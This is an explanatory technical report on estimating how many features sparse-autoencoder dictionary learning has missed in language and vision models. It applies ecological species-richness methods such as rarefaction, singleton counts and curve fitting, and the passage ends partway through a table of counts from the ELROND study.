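# Estimating how many features a dictionary-learning search has missed

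## What it means for a feature search to miss something

Dictionary learning is a family of methods for breaking a neural network's internal activity into parts that a person can interpret. Researchers apply it mostly to language models, where the parts can number in the millions and correspond to things like the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in computer code. The method does not show how many parts it has missed, so someone who has found ten million cannot tell directly whether ten thousand remain or ten billion. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest from a limited survey, and they have developed statistical estimators for it. Whether those estimators help here depends on what "missing" means, since it can mean several things.

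### Features and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers, called its activations. These numbers can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per number. A common working hypothesis is that the model represents properties of the input, such as "this text is in French", as directions in that space. These properties are called features. When a feature is present, the activations contain some multiple of its direction, and when several are present, their contributions add together.

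A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions but a great many more nearly perpendicular ones. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than they have dimensions. When one feature is active, features with overlapping directions then appear slightly active too. This interference does little harm if most features are absent most of the time. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated superposition in small networks whose true features the researchers had chosen. One network was trained to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, it stored only the two most important. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them, in directions that were no longer perpendicular.

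The number of features can therefore exceed the number of dimensions. The number of dimensions is public for many models, but it is little help in estimating the number of features.

### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for recovering these directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild a model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Each entry is a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model from the AI company Anthropic, and their formulas are typical. The encoder computes how active latent $i$ is on an activation vector $x$:

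$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ and $b_i$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero, so that a latent stays silent unless the match is good enough. The decoder then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of the latents' directions $d_i$, plus a constant $c$:

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, d_i$$

The number $F$ is the width of the SAE. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

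$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} f_i(x)\, \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any token, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In all three, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

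Many papers call latents "features", but a latent is part of an SAE fitted to the model and may or may not capture one of the model's features. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) cites a caution in the release of Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, that 30 million latents would not establish 30 million features, since many of them probably overlap.

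Researchers call a latent dead if it never fires. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which left the largest with about 12 million alive. The training recipe may explain the 65% even if the model was not running out of features, because a latent that stops firing gets little further opportunity to learn. Shi and colleagues report that in work on other SAEs the dead share reached 90% at large widths without any remedy, while a better recipe held it to 7% in an SAE with 16 million latents trained on activations from GPT-4. Some of the "dead" latents may also just be rare, since a latent that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has about a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size (calculated from the definition,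 treating firings as independent).

### Why training gives no sign that the search is complete

A researcher chooses a dictionary's width, the number of latents it has, before training begins. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on the same layer of 512 neurons. They looked for a simple measure of whether an SAE was working and reported finding none that was satisfactory.

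The loss does not show when a feature search is finished. Templeton and colleagues found that, with the best split of computing power between dictionary width and training time, the loss fell roughly as a power law over the range they tested, and a power law has no sharp bend to mark a stopping point. They wrote that they had no estimate of how many features Sonnet contains and did not know how they would tell when they had found them all. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short.

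Low reconstruction loss does not guarantee that a dictionary is complete. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data built from a known dictionary, in which some features systematically occurred together. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the whole dictionary. The cosine similarity between a true direction and the closest learned one (1 for identical directions) was typically between 0.5 and 0.7, well below the 0.95 required for recovery. The experiment covered only ten of 165 planned settings, and it does not show how often the same thing happens in real models.

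### Three things "missed" can mean

The simplest meaning of "an SAE missed a feature" is that the same procedure would have found the feature with more effort, just as a surveyor who spent another month in the forest would have recorded a few more beetle species. Ecologists use "missed" in this sense. *A more reliable species richness estimator based on the Gamma–Poisson model* explains in its introduction that the true number of species is the number in the sample plus the number that did not appear in it, and that the second number depends on how much sampling took place.

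The model may also represent a feature that this procedure cannot find, however long it runs. One example is a pair of features that always occur together. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions. The loss formula above shows why an SAE would tend to merge them. By that formula, if the two directions are perpendicular, of unit length and always active at the same strength $a$, two separate latents incur a penalty proportional to $2a$. A single latent pointing along their sum reconstructs the activations equally well with a penalty proportional to $\sqrt{2}\,a$, or about $1.4a$, so merging gives the lower loss even with more data of the same kind.

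Shi and colleagues describe a proposal that activations contain a dense component as well as a sparse one. If so, a method that looks for sparse structure can miss part of the dense component even when training succeeds. A model may also develop a feature across several layers, in which case an SAE fitted to one layer has access only to what is present there. The choice of training text can also cause a search to miss features. Templeton and colleagues trained on data that contained none of the "Human" and "Assistant" dialogues used to finetune Claude. Some of their latents responded to such dialogues anyway, but a feature active only in that format could not have appeared in the training sample.

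In the third sense, a search misses something when it fails to find a feature needed for a particular purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a model is deceiving its users cares about only a few of the features an SAE might have missed. A dictionary could be complete for her purpose despite lacking millions of features, but useless if it lacked one of those few. A missing latent doesn't always mean missing information, since a combination of other latents is enough for some purposes. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City, even if no latent stood for the city alone.

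A statistical estimator covers only the missed features that more of the same effort would find. It works from how often each feature has turned up so far. If many features have turned up exactly once, others with similar chances have probably not turned up yet. Features that the procedure can never detect do not affect these counts, whether the model contains ten of them or ten million, so even a perfect estimate would leave them out. The estimator also counts features equally regardless of their purpose, so a feature for deception counts the same as one for semicolons.

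### The number of missing features and the missing mass

Even among the features that more effort would find, there are two quantities to estimate, and they can differ enormously. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, define both for a population of $S$ types, where type $\ell$ has probability $p_\ell$ and has appeared $N_\ell$ times in the sample:

$$\text{number missing} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}(N_\ell = 0), \qquad \text{missing mass} = \sum_{\ell=1}^{S} p_\ell\, \mathbb{1}(N_\ell = 0)$$

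The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The missing mass is therefore the probability that the next draw is of a type nobody has seen.

Suppose a model has 1,000 features, and a search has found the 100 most common, which account for 95% of all feature occurrences. The other 900 share the remaining 5% equally. The search has missed 90% of the features, but the missing mass, meaning the share of occurrences that belong to missed features, is only 5%. Each found feature accounts for about one occurrence in 105 on average, and each missing feature for one in 18,000, so the rest will take much longer to find than the first hundred did. Vipulanandan and colleagues give a milder example, in which they asked a language model the same question fifteen times. The answers had six distinct meanings with a combined probability of 0.79, and the researchers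 modelled the remainder as 21 unseen meanings with a probability of 0.01 each. In that case 78% of the meanings (21 of 27) were missing, with a missing mass of 21%.

Neural features add a complication because a single token carries many of them at once. Statisticians describe such data with feature allocation models. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) estimates the expected number of unseen features in one additional observation, which can exceed one. If each token in the invented model has 20 active features, a missing mass of 5% means that tokens carry, on average, one feature that the search has not found. If the 20 were independent draws, about 64% of tokens would carry at least one such feature, so a small missing mass can leave most of the text only partly explained.

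### More tokens, more runs or greater width

Anyone who plans to search harder must also decide what "harder" means. One can take a single trained SAE and pass more text through it, counting the latents that fire at least once. That count can never exceed the width, and it levels off at the number of latents that text of this kind is able to activate. It answers a question about one dictionary and says very little about the model. (Training the SAE on more tokens is a different matter, since it changes the dictionary itself.)

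Alternatively, one can repeat the training, changing only the random seed, and pool the resulting latents. Different seeds yield partly different latents, so the pool grows, and the quantity to estimate is how many features this recipe can reach at this width. Unlike the token count, pooling requires a rule for deciding when latents from two runs are the same feature.

One way to look for missed features is to train a wider dictionary and see which new latents appear. Templeton and colleagues found a group of latents for earthquakes in the 4-million and 34-million SAEs that had no counterpart among the nearby latents of the 1-million SAE. Wider dictionaries also split old latents into more specific ones, so some of the added latents only describe in finer detail what was already found.

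Whether a missing feature is "not yet found" or "cannot be found" depends on the kind of effort added to the search. A feature too rare for any SAE with a million latents to learn will never be found by training more SAEs of that size with new seeds, but it can eventually be found by training wider ones. An estimate of the number of missing features is therefore unclear unless it specifies which kind of effort is being extrapolated.

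### Why researchers want a complete list

Interest in completeness came from AI safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model would never behave in certain ways, such as deliberately deceiving, and argued that being able to list every feature would be a significant step towards this. A full list would let researchers make claims about all features, and so cover problems nobody had thought to look for. They thought it more plausible to claim that no feature related to deception takes part in certain computations than that no such feature exists, since a model that represents the world will represent deception too. Chris Olah, a co-author and researcher at Anthropic, returned to the idea in *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He wrote that a complete set of features might provide "a hook to enumerate over", but called the whole idea vague and highly speculative.

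A single missed feature can make a claim about every feature false, even when the missing mass is small.

In a July 2024 note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, Olah gave a reason to doubt that the list could ever be completed. An SAE had resolved 13 million features, some of which corresponded to neighbourhoods of San Francisco, yet Claude could also answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah supposed that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. Applying that factor to the whole dictionary gives more than a billion features (13 million times 100). Olah compared these rare features to dark matter and thought they might be the vast majority. He also thought that without a significant breakthrough, it might be effectively impossible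 to resolve any feature below some frequency.

Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although Sonnet could list them all. They also found that an SAE is likely to have a latent for a concept only if the concept's frequency is above roughly one over the number of alive latents. If that relationship holds, an SAE would need about a billion alive latents to be likely to have one for a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

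The weak step in this argument is inferring features from knowledge. Claude could answer a question about a coffee shop without having a feature dedicated to that shop, because a combination of more general features might be enough, as in the New York example. The figure of a hundred is also a guess about San Francisco, so the total is best taken as an argument that the number of features could be very large. Olah added in passing that the rare features would be less important because they are uncommon. That is reasonable if importance means missing mass, but it is a much less safe assumption for an auditor, since the behaviour she fears may be one that a model shows only in rare circumstances. Olah thought it possible, but very uncertain, that more efficient forms of dictionary learning could resolve such features.

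## Deciding when two runs have found the same feature

Training an SAE four times with different random seeds produces four dictionaries, each in an arbitrary order, so latent 500 in one run has no connection with latent 500 in another. Researchers use a matching rule to decide which latents are the same feature. The rule has several parts, and changing any of them can change the count.

### Which latents to count

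The researcher can drop dead latents, but she must choose how much text to test them on. A smaller sample makes more rare latents look dead. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) used 500,000 tokens, a twentieth of Templeton and colleagues' sample. One SAE that Braun and colleagues trained on the small language model GPT-2 began with 46,080 latents and ended with about 26,000 alive.

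Some researchers also set a minimum firing rate. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026), which matches latents between layers of one model, kept only Gemma-2-2B latents with at least 30 activations in 1.28 million tokens, or about one in 43,000. Such a floor removes rare latents, which are the most likely to appear in only one run. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-2 latents with a counterpart in at most 5% of other runs fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for those with a counterpart in at least 95% of runs. A high floor can therefore make a search look more complete than it is, unless the researcher says that the estimate covers only features above the floor.

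She may also want to count only latents that a person can understand. In the usual test, a language model reads passages on which the latent fires and writes an explanation. A model then uses the explanation to predict which other passages make the latent fire, and the share of correct predictions is called the detection score. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, scored SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia-160M, another small language model. They used equal numbers of active and inactive passages, so guessing would score about 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a cutoff at 0.8 would discard three quarters of the dictionary.

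### The random-network control

A latent's explanation can score well even if the network never learned the feature. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the activations. In many settings, especially with larger models, explanations of these latents scored about as well as those of latents from the trained models. Scores fell to nearly chance when the researchers gave a trained model a fresh random vector for every token, so the test does not give high scores to every set of latents.

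Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has sparse structure, which a random network may pass on. Latents from the randomised models tended to fire on one or a few tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A count of interpretable latents can therefore include many that reflect the text rather than anything the network learned. A researcher can see how many there might be by repeating the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the network.

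Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control for reappearance across seeds. On a randomly initialised GPT-2, latents could still get high detection scores, but few of them recurred from run to run over a wide range of matching thresholds. Recurrence is thus a better screen than interpretability in this case. However, latents that do not recur are singletons, and having many singletons raises the estimated number of unseen features. An estimator applied to the random network would therefore return many missing features, even though the network has learned nothing.

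Another control randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs with frozen random encoders or decoders did only modestly worse than fully trained ones on some common measures, including how well the model predicts text from the reconstruction. Good reconstruction is therefore also weak evidence that individual latents should be counted.

### Measuring similarity

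The cheapest way to compare latent $i$ in one run with latent $j$ in another is the cosine of the angle between their directions in the decoder, or decoder vectors:

$$\cos(d_i, d'_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d'_j}{\lVert d_i \rVert\, \lVert d'_j \rVert}$$

The calculation requires only the SAEs' weights. The same formula works for encoder vectors, the weights $w_i$ that help determine when a latent fires. Paulo and Belrose found that the encoder and decoder cosines were strongly correlated. They counted a latent as shared only if matching by encoder and matching by decoder both paired it with the same latent in the other SAE, with both cosines at least 0.7.

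A researcher can also pass the same inputs through both SAEs and compare when the latents fire. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) does this for a vision model, matching latents by their average activation on each of 50,000 images. Matching by decoder cosine similarity ranked the training methods in the same order. This is reassuring for comparing methods, but the two ways of matching could still give different numbers of matches.

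Two latents can also point in the same direction but fire on different inputs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested matches by comparing the latents' effects on a vision network's output. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer, recorded the change in output, and then did the same with its counterpart from another run. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first change. As a check, Li shuffled the encoder vectors within copies of the SAEs and left the decoder vectors unchanged. Each latent then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1 with its counterpart, but all 640 pairs failed.

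In the three main settings, every pair that passed had both cosines above 0.7. But many pairs above 0.7 failed (208 of 512 in one setting and 226 of 2,016 in another), so by this standard a threshold of 0.7 produced false matches.

The standard is a demanding one. Li also compared what the two latents add at the layer itself, using the error

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

where $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine between the latents' activations across the inputs, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. With a limit of 0.25, this error predicted the result of the output test for about 99% of pairs. If $c$ is 0.7 and the latents fire on exactly the same inputs in the same proportions, the lowest value the error can take is 0.51, twice the limit. To get below the limit, $c$ must be at least 0.87 (both figures calculated here from the formula). Someone who wants to count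 features that are interchangeable between runs should therefore set a threshold well above 0.7. A looser one may be enough to tell whether the runs found roughly the same thing.

### One-to-one or nearest-neighbour matching

Once every pair of latents has a similarity score, the researcher can match latents in two ways. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. If the two SAEs have equal width, it pairs every latent, including those with no real counterpart, so the researcher still needs a threshold to remove bad pairs. Nearest-neighbour matching takes much less computation. It matches each latent to the most similar one in the other run, even if that one has already been matched to another latent.

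In practice the two methods nearly agree. Gerasimov and colleagues found that, in GPT-2 SAEs, 97.8% of the latents matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose found that switching methods barely changed the share of latents matched. When a latent's nearest neighbour was closer than its Hungarian partner, that neighbour was paired with a different latent.

The two methods can disagree when one run has a single latent for the days of the week and another has separate latents for weekdays and weekends. Nearest-neighbour matching may pair both narrower latents with the broad one, while the Hungarian algorithm, which matches one-to-one, leaves one unmatched, so it appears to be a new feature. Both groups compared SAEs of equal width. When widths differ, one-to-one matching has to leave some latents unmatched, so the two methods may not agree as closely.

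### Where to set the threshold

A common threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.7, or an angle of about 46 degrees. In the 768-dimensional space of GPT-2's smallest version, the cosine between two random directions is typically within a few hundredths of zero, so unrelated directions almost never reach 0.7 by chance. False matches are therefore more likely to come from related features, such as those for two kinds of legal phrase, than from coincidence.

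Paulo and Belrose found that cosines between matched latents formed two clusters, one high and one low. A threshold between the clusters is fairly safe, because moving it slightly reclassifies few latents. Other SAEs have many latents with intermediate cosines. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with SAEs trained on 500 million, using essentially Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared latent. Because the runs differed in their training data, the percentages of shared latents do not measure agreement between seeds, but they show how much can depend on the threshold.

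| Latents shared, from Ghosh and colleagues | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, BatchTopK | 72.8% | 49.5% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, ReLU | 61.7% | 41.4% | 29.5% |
| Pythia-160M, BatchTopK | 61.6% | 38.1% | 14.9% |
| Pythia-160M, ReLU | 65.9% | 42.5% | 32.2% |

(ReLU is the SAE design described earlier. BatchTopK drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the largest activations in each batch.)

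For the BatchTopK SAE on Qwen3-8B, lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.3 quadruples the shared fraction. It also changes which SAE type looks more reproducible on that model, from ReLU at 0.7 to BatchTopK at 0.5 and 0.3. When Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold on GPT-2, stricter thresholds lowered the fraction of stable latents for every SAE type but did not change how the types ranked.

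Low thresholds let in some very poor matches. Ghosh and colleagues describe two latents that encoder and decoder matching both paired, with an average cosine similarity between 0.4 and 0.6. One responded to medical words, particularly about cancer, and the other to mathematical expressions and code. No single threshold suits every SAE, so completeness estimates should be reported at several thresholds.

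### Merging three or more runs

Similarity is not transitive, so latent A can match B and B can match C even when A does not match C. Suppose the three latents come from different runs and their decoder vectors lie in one plane at angles of 0, 40 and 80 degrees. The cosine between neighbours is 0.77, so at a threshold of 0.7, A matches B and B matches C. The cosine between A and C is only 0.17. If both matches have cosine $\theta$, the cosine between A and C can be as low as $2\theta^2 - 1$. At 0.7 that is $-0.02$, so A and C could be perpendicular.

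The researcher therefore also needs a rule for merging matches. She counts one feature here if she treats any chain of matches as a single feature, but two if she requires every member of a group to match every other.

Gerasimov and colleagues merged latents greedily, going run by run and adding each latent to a pool only if its cosine with everything already there was below 0.7. In the example, the order A, B, C gives two features, because B matches A and is left out, and C doesn't match A. Starting with B gives one, because A and C both match it. They wanted the pool as a starting point for training new SAEs, where an arbitrary order does little harm. For a count of features, it would be better to repeat the merge in several random orders and report the range.

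One way around the problem is to choose a run as an anchor and count how many other runs contain a match for each of its latents. Gerasimov and colleagues measured reappearance this way, using 95 comparison runs. But this method doesn't count features missing from the anchor.

### Building the incidence table

After merging, the researcher can record the results in an incidence table with one row per feature and one column per run. A 1 means the run found the feature. Here is an invented example with four runs.

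| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Runs containing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Percent signs | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Adverbs of frequency | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Legal citations | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Comparative adjectives | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Earthquakes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Security flaws in code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
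| Surnames beginning "Mc" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Surnames beginning "Hart" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Two features appear in exactly one run and three features appear in exactly two runs, so $Q_1 = 2$ and $Q_2 = 3$. The usual estimators of the number of unseen features rise with $Q_1$ and fall with $Q_2$.

Suppose the two latents for comparative adjectives have a cosine of 0.68 and the threshold is 0.7. The researcher misses the match, so one row with two entries becomes two rows with one entry each. If she instead gets that match right but wrongly merges the two surname latents, a doubleton replaces the two singletons.

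| Matching | Features found | $Q_1$ | $Q_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10 | 2 | 3 |
| One missed match | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| One false match | 9 | 0 | 4 |

Missed matches generally raise the estimate of unseen features, and false matches lower it. There are exceptions. For example, if missed matches split a feature found in all four runs into two pairs, the estimate falls because the split adds two doubletons and no singletons.

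In large dictionaries, even a small matching error rate can produce many false singletons. If four runs with 16,384 latents each had found exactly the same features, the true $Q_1$ would be zero, but a rule that failed to match 1% of the latents with any of their counterparts would still produce about 655 singletons.

Some singletons arise when runs divide the same part of the activation space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues built synthetic data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the runs recovered similar subspaces for the 20 as a group. A researcher who matches latents one by one would record many of the latents for these 20 as separate rare features, and she could not discover by changing the threshold that the runs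 had largely found the same region.

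## Drawing and extrapolating a saturation curve

A saturation curve plots the number of distinct features found against the effort spent looking for them. If the curve has flattened, more of the same effort will find little. If it is still climbing, its shape gives some idea of how many new features the next stretch of effort will find, but much less idea of how many there are in total.

### From the incidence table to a curve

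The researcher first chooses a unit of effort, such as a document, a block of 1,000 tokens or a training run. Everything else has to stay the same from one unit to the next, including the width, the training recipe, the source of the text and the matching rule. Otherwise the curve reflects changes in the setup as well as the amount of effort.

The order of the units changes the curve. In the invented table of four runs, adding the runs in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives running totals of 7, 9, 10 and 10 features, and the search looks finished. The order 2, 4, 1, 3 gives 6, 8, 9 and 10, and the search still seems to be finding things. Rarefaction removes this accident by averaging over every possible order. There is no need to shuffle anything, because a formula gives the average directly. If $Q_k$ is the number of features found in exactly $k$ of the $n$ units, the expected number found in a random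 choice of $m$ units is

$$D(m) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} Q_k \left[1 - \binom{n-k}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}\right]$$

The ratio inside the brackets is the chance that the $m$ chosen units miss all $k$ units that contain the feature. For the invented table, the formula gives 6.5, 8.5, 9.5 and 10. *Species Abundance Distribution and Species Accumulation Curve* (Li and Li, 2020) gives a version for effort on a continuous scale, in which a feature seen $k$ times in the whole search would have turned up within a fraction $f$ of the effort with probability $1-(1-f)^k$.

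The curve also needs an interval. In Li and Li's model of sampling, the number of features found follows a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean, so a search that has found 10,000 features has a 95% interval of roughly 9,800 to 10,200. This interval covers only sampling variation, and matching errors can easily move the count by more than 200. The spread between different orders can't serve as the interval, because every order ends at the same total and the spread shrinks to zero at the end of the curve, where the uncertainty matters most.

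### What the slope at the end estimates

The last step of the rarefied curve always equals $Q_1/n$, the number of singletons divided by the number of units, because leaving out one unit at random loses exactly the features that appeared only in that unit. This step estimates how many new features the next unit will add. In the example, the curve's last step is from 9.5 to 10, so a fifth run should add about half a feature. An average run contains 6.5 features, so the estimated missing mass is 0.5/6.5, or about 8%.

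With a realistic number of singletons, the slope is fairly precise. Its standard error is $\sqrt{Q_1}/n$ by Li and Li's variance formula. For example, 400 singletons in ten runs would give an estimate of 40 new features in the next run, with a 95% interval of about 36 to 44.

Even an accurate estimate of the curve's slope does not determine the total number of features. Ayed and colleagues simulated a population of 100,000 features in which the $j$-th most common appeared in a unit with probability $1/j^{1.2}$. After 250 units, the expected number of new features in the next unit was 1.35. Their estimator also gave 1.35, with an interval of 0.92 to 1.93. By then the search would have found about 430 features (calculated here from their probability formula), so more than 99% were still missing.

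*Robust estimation of microbial diversity in theory and in practice* (2013) explains why a saturation curve reveals little about the number of very rare features. When features are so rare that each turns up at most once, their contribution to the curve depends on their combined frequency and hardly at all on how many there are. Suppose that rare features make up 1% of all occurrences and a search has drawn 1,000 occurrences. The search will have found an average of 9.95 rare features if 1,000 equally rare ones exist, and 10.00 if a million do (both figures calculated here). This difference is too small to distinguish the two cases, however carefully the curve is drawn.

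### Fitting a formula to the curve

Researchers who still want to estimate the total number of features usually fit a formula to the curve and extend it. The main candidates are below, where $t$ is effort and $D(t)$ is the number of features found.

| Form | Formula | Implied total |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential approach to a ceiling | $D = a(1 - e^{-bt})$ | $a$ |
| Michaelis-Menten | $D = at/(b+t)$ | $a$ |
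| Power law | $D = at^z$, with $0<z<1$ | No limit |
| Power law with an offset | $D = a[(t+h)^z - h^z]$ | No limit if $a>0$ and $0<z<1$; $-ah^z$ if both $a$ and $z$ are negative |

Each form assumes something different about how common the features are. The exponential form assumes that every feature is equally easy to find, which is hardly plausible for neural features. The Michaelis-Menten form allows detection rates to vary, and its $b$ is the effort needed to find half the total. A power law assumes an endless supply of ever rarer features. The offset form includes nearly all of these as special cases. It becomes a plain power law when $h=0$ and Michaelis-Menten when $z=-1$, and as $z$ approaches zero it becomes a logarithm, which rises without limit but very slowly. Moving $z$ from just below zero to just above it barely alters the curve over a modest range of effort, but changes the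 estimated total from finite to infinite.

Li and Li plotted four curves that all reach 200 species at an effort of 5, and found it hard to tell from the plot which was which, except that the power law starts more steeply. The numbers below, calculated for this report from their settings, extend the four curves beyond that effort.

| Form | Found at half the effort | Found so far | At twice the effort | At 100 times the effort | Total |
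|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 168 | 200 | 207 | 207 | 207 |
| Michaelis-Menten | 156 | 200 | 233 | 279 | 280 |
| Logarithm | 149 | 200 | 254 | 576 | No limit |
| Power law | 159 | 200 | 252 | 928 | No limit |

The different forms of curve are easier to tell apart on a plot of the slope than on a plot of the count. Plotting one over the slope against effort turns a logarithmic curve into a straight line. Li and Li treat a downward bend from that line as a sign that the total has no limit.

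A good fit over the observed range is weak evidence for a ceiling. In *Extrapolation and Species-Area Models*, a guide to a software package for ecologists, Colling warns that two formulas can have almost identical errors on the data and still predict very different ceilings. Colling advises requiring at least ten points on the curve, fitting several formulas, and reporting the range of ceilings from those that fit about equally well. Colling also suggests trusting predictions only up to about twice the effort already spent. Li and Li reach the same limit mathematically. The rarefaction formula can be used to predict the curve beyond the data, as Good and Toulmin proposed, but the expansion behind it is only guaranteed to converge up to twice the observed effort.

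*Species richness estimation with high diversity but spurious singletons* (2016) also describes inference from rarefied curves as statistically inadmissible, because for any estimator that uses a rarefied sample, some estimator that uses the full sample has a lower average error. The points on the curve all come from the same table, so a fitting program that treats them as independent measurements will report intervals that are too narrow. It is safer to use the curve to illustrate the search and to calculate any estimate of the total from the whole table.

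### Tokens, runs and width

A curve over tokens has a known upper limit, which is the number of latents in the SAE. When the curve flattens, the sample includes enough text to activate nearly every latent that text of this kind can activate. This is worth checking before comparing runs, because a sample that is too small would miss rare latents in all of them.

A curve over runs, such as the one Paulo and Belrose drew for nine seeds, is closer to the curves ecologists draw, because a feature found in one run stays on the list as more runs are added.

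A curve over width isn't a sampling curve, because each width is a new dictionary trained from scratch. An SAE with 4,096 latents may have lost some of the latents found by one with 2,048, or split them into more specific ones. The count can even fall as width grows. There are no singletons at the end of the curve, so its slope does not estimate the missing mass. The widths also have a natural order, so there are no random orderings to average over. Matching the latents across widths and pooling them would make the count cumulative, but a wide dictionary and a narrow one would still have very different chances of containing a rare feature.

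Theory gives another reason for caution. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, model training as allocating $N$ latents among features to minimize the loss. They assume that the $i$-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If each feature is either present or absent, it needs only one latent, and the best SAE assigns one to each of the $N$ most common features. The width curve is then the straight line $D(N)=N$ until every feature has a latent, so it looks the same whether the SAE has found half of the features or a thousandth of them.

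Some features may instead be manifolds, meaning that they vary continuously in several dimensions, like a position on a circle. An SAE can cover a circle with a few latents or with dozens, each responding to a shorter arc, and its loss keeps falling a little as it adds more. Suppose the loss on each feature falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when $n$ latents cover it. If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the number of features found still grows in proportion to width. If $\beta$ is smaller, it grows only as

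$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

because common manifolds take up latents that could have gone to rarer features. In one simulation, a single manifold among otherwise simple features was enough to hold an SAE with 100 million latents to 3 million features. The other 97 million latents need not have been dead, so a count of alive latents would have overstated the features found by a factor of more than 30. Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real SAEs behave this way. When they trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the origin, the loss levelled off early, and if real features have that geometry the problem may be small.

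Extrapolating over width has already misled researchers about reconstruction loss. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues first fitted a plain power law, $L = An^{-\alpha}$ for width $n$, to the loss of SAEs trained on a GPT-4-series model. When they had a wider range of widths, they added a floor, $L = An^{-\alpha} + B$. The two formulas give nearly the same loss when $B$ is small compared with $An^{-\alpha}$, so the narrower range did not reveal the floor.

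### The ELROND counts

In *ELROND*, Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026) published one of the few width curves detailed enough to work through. They studied how images of a monster can differ when generated by a diffusion model, which makes images from random noise and a text prompt. They generated many images from the same prompt and paired them. For each pair, they calculated the change to the numbers representing the word "monster" that would push the model from one image towards the other. They then trained SAEs of six widths on 50,000 of these changes, or gradients, allowing 32 latents to be active on each gradient. They counted a latent as active if at least one gradient activated it.

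| Width | Active latents | Share of latents active | Growth from previous width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 1,497 | 73.1% | |
| 4,096 | 2,228 | 54.4% | × 1.49 |
| 8,192 | 3,151 | 38.5% | × 1.41 |
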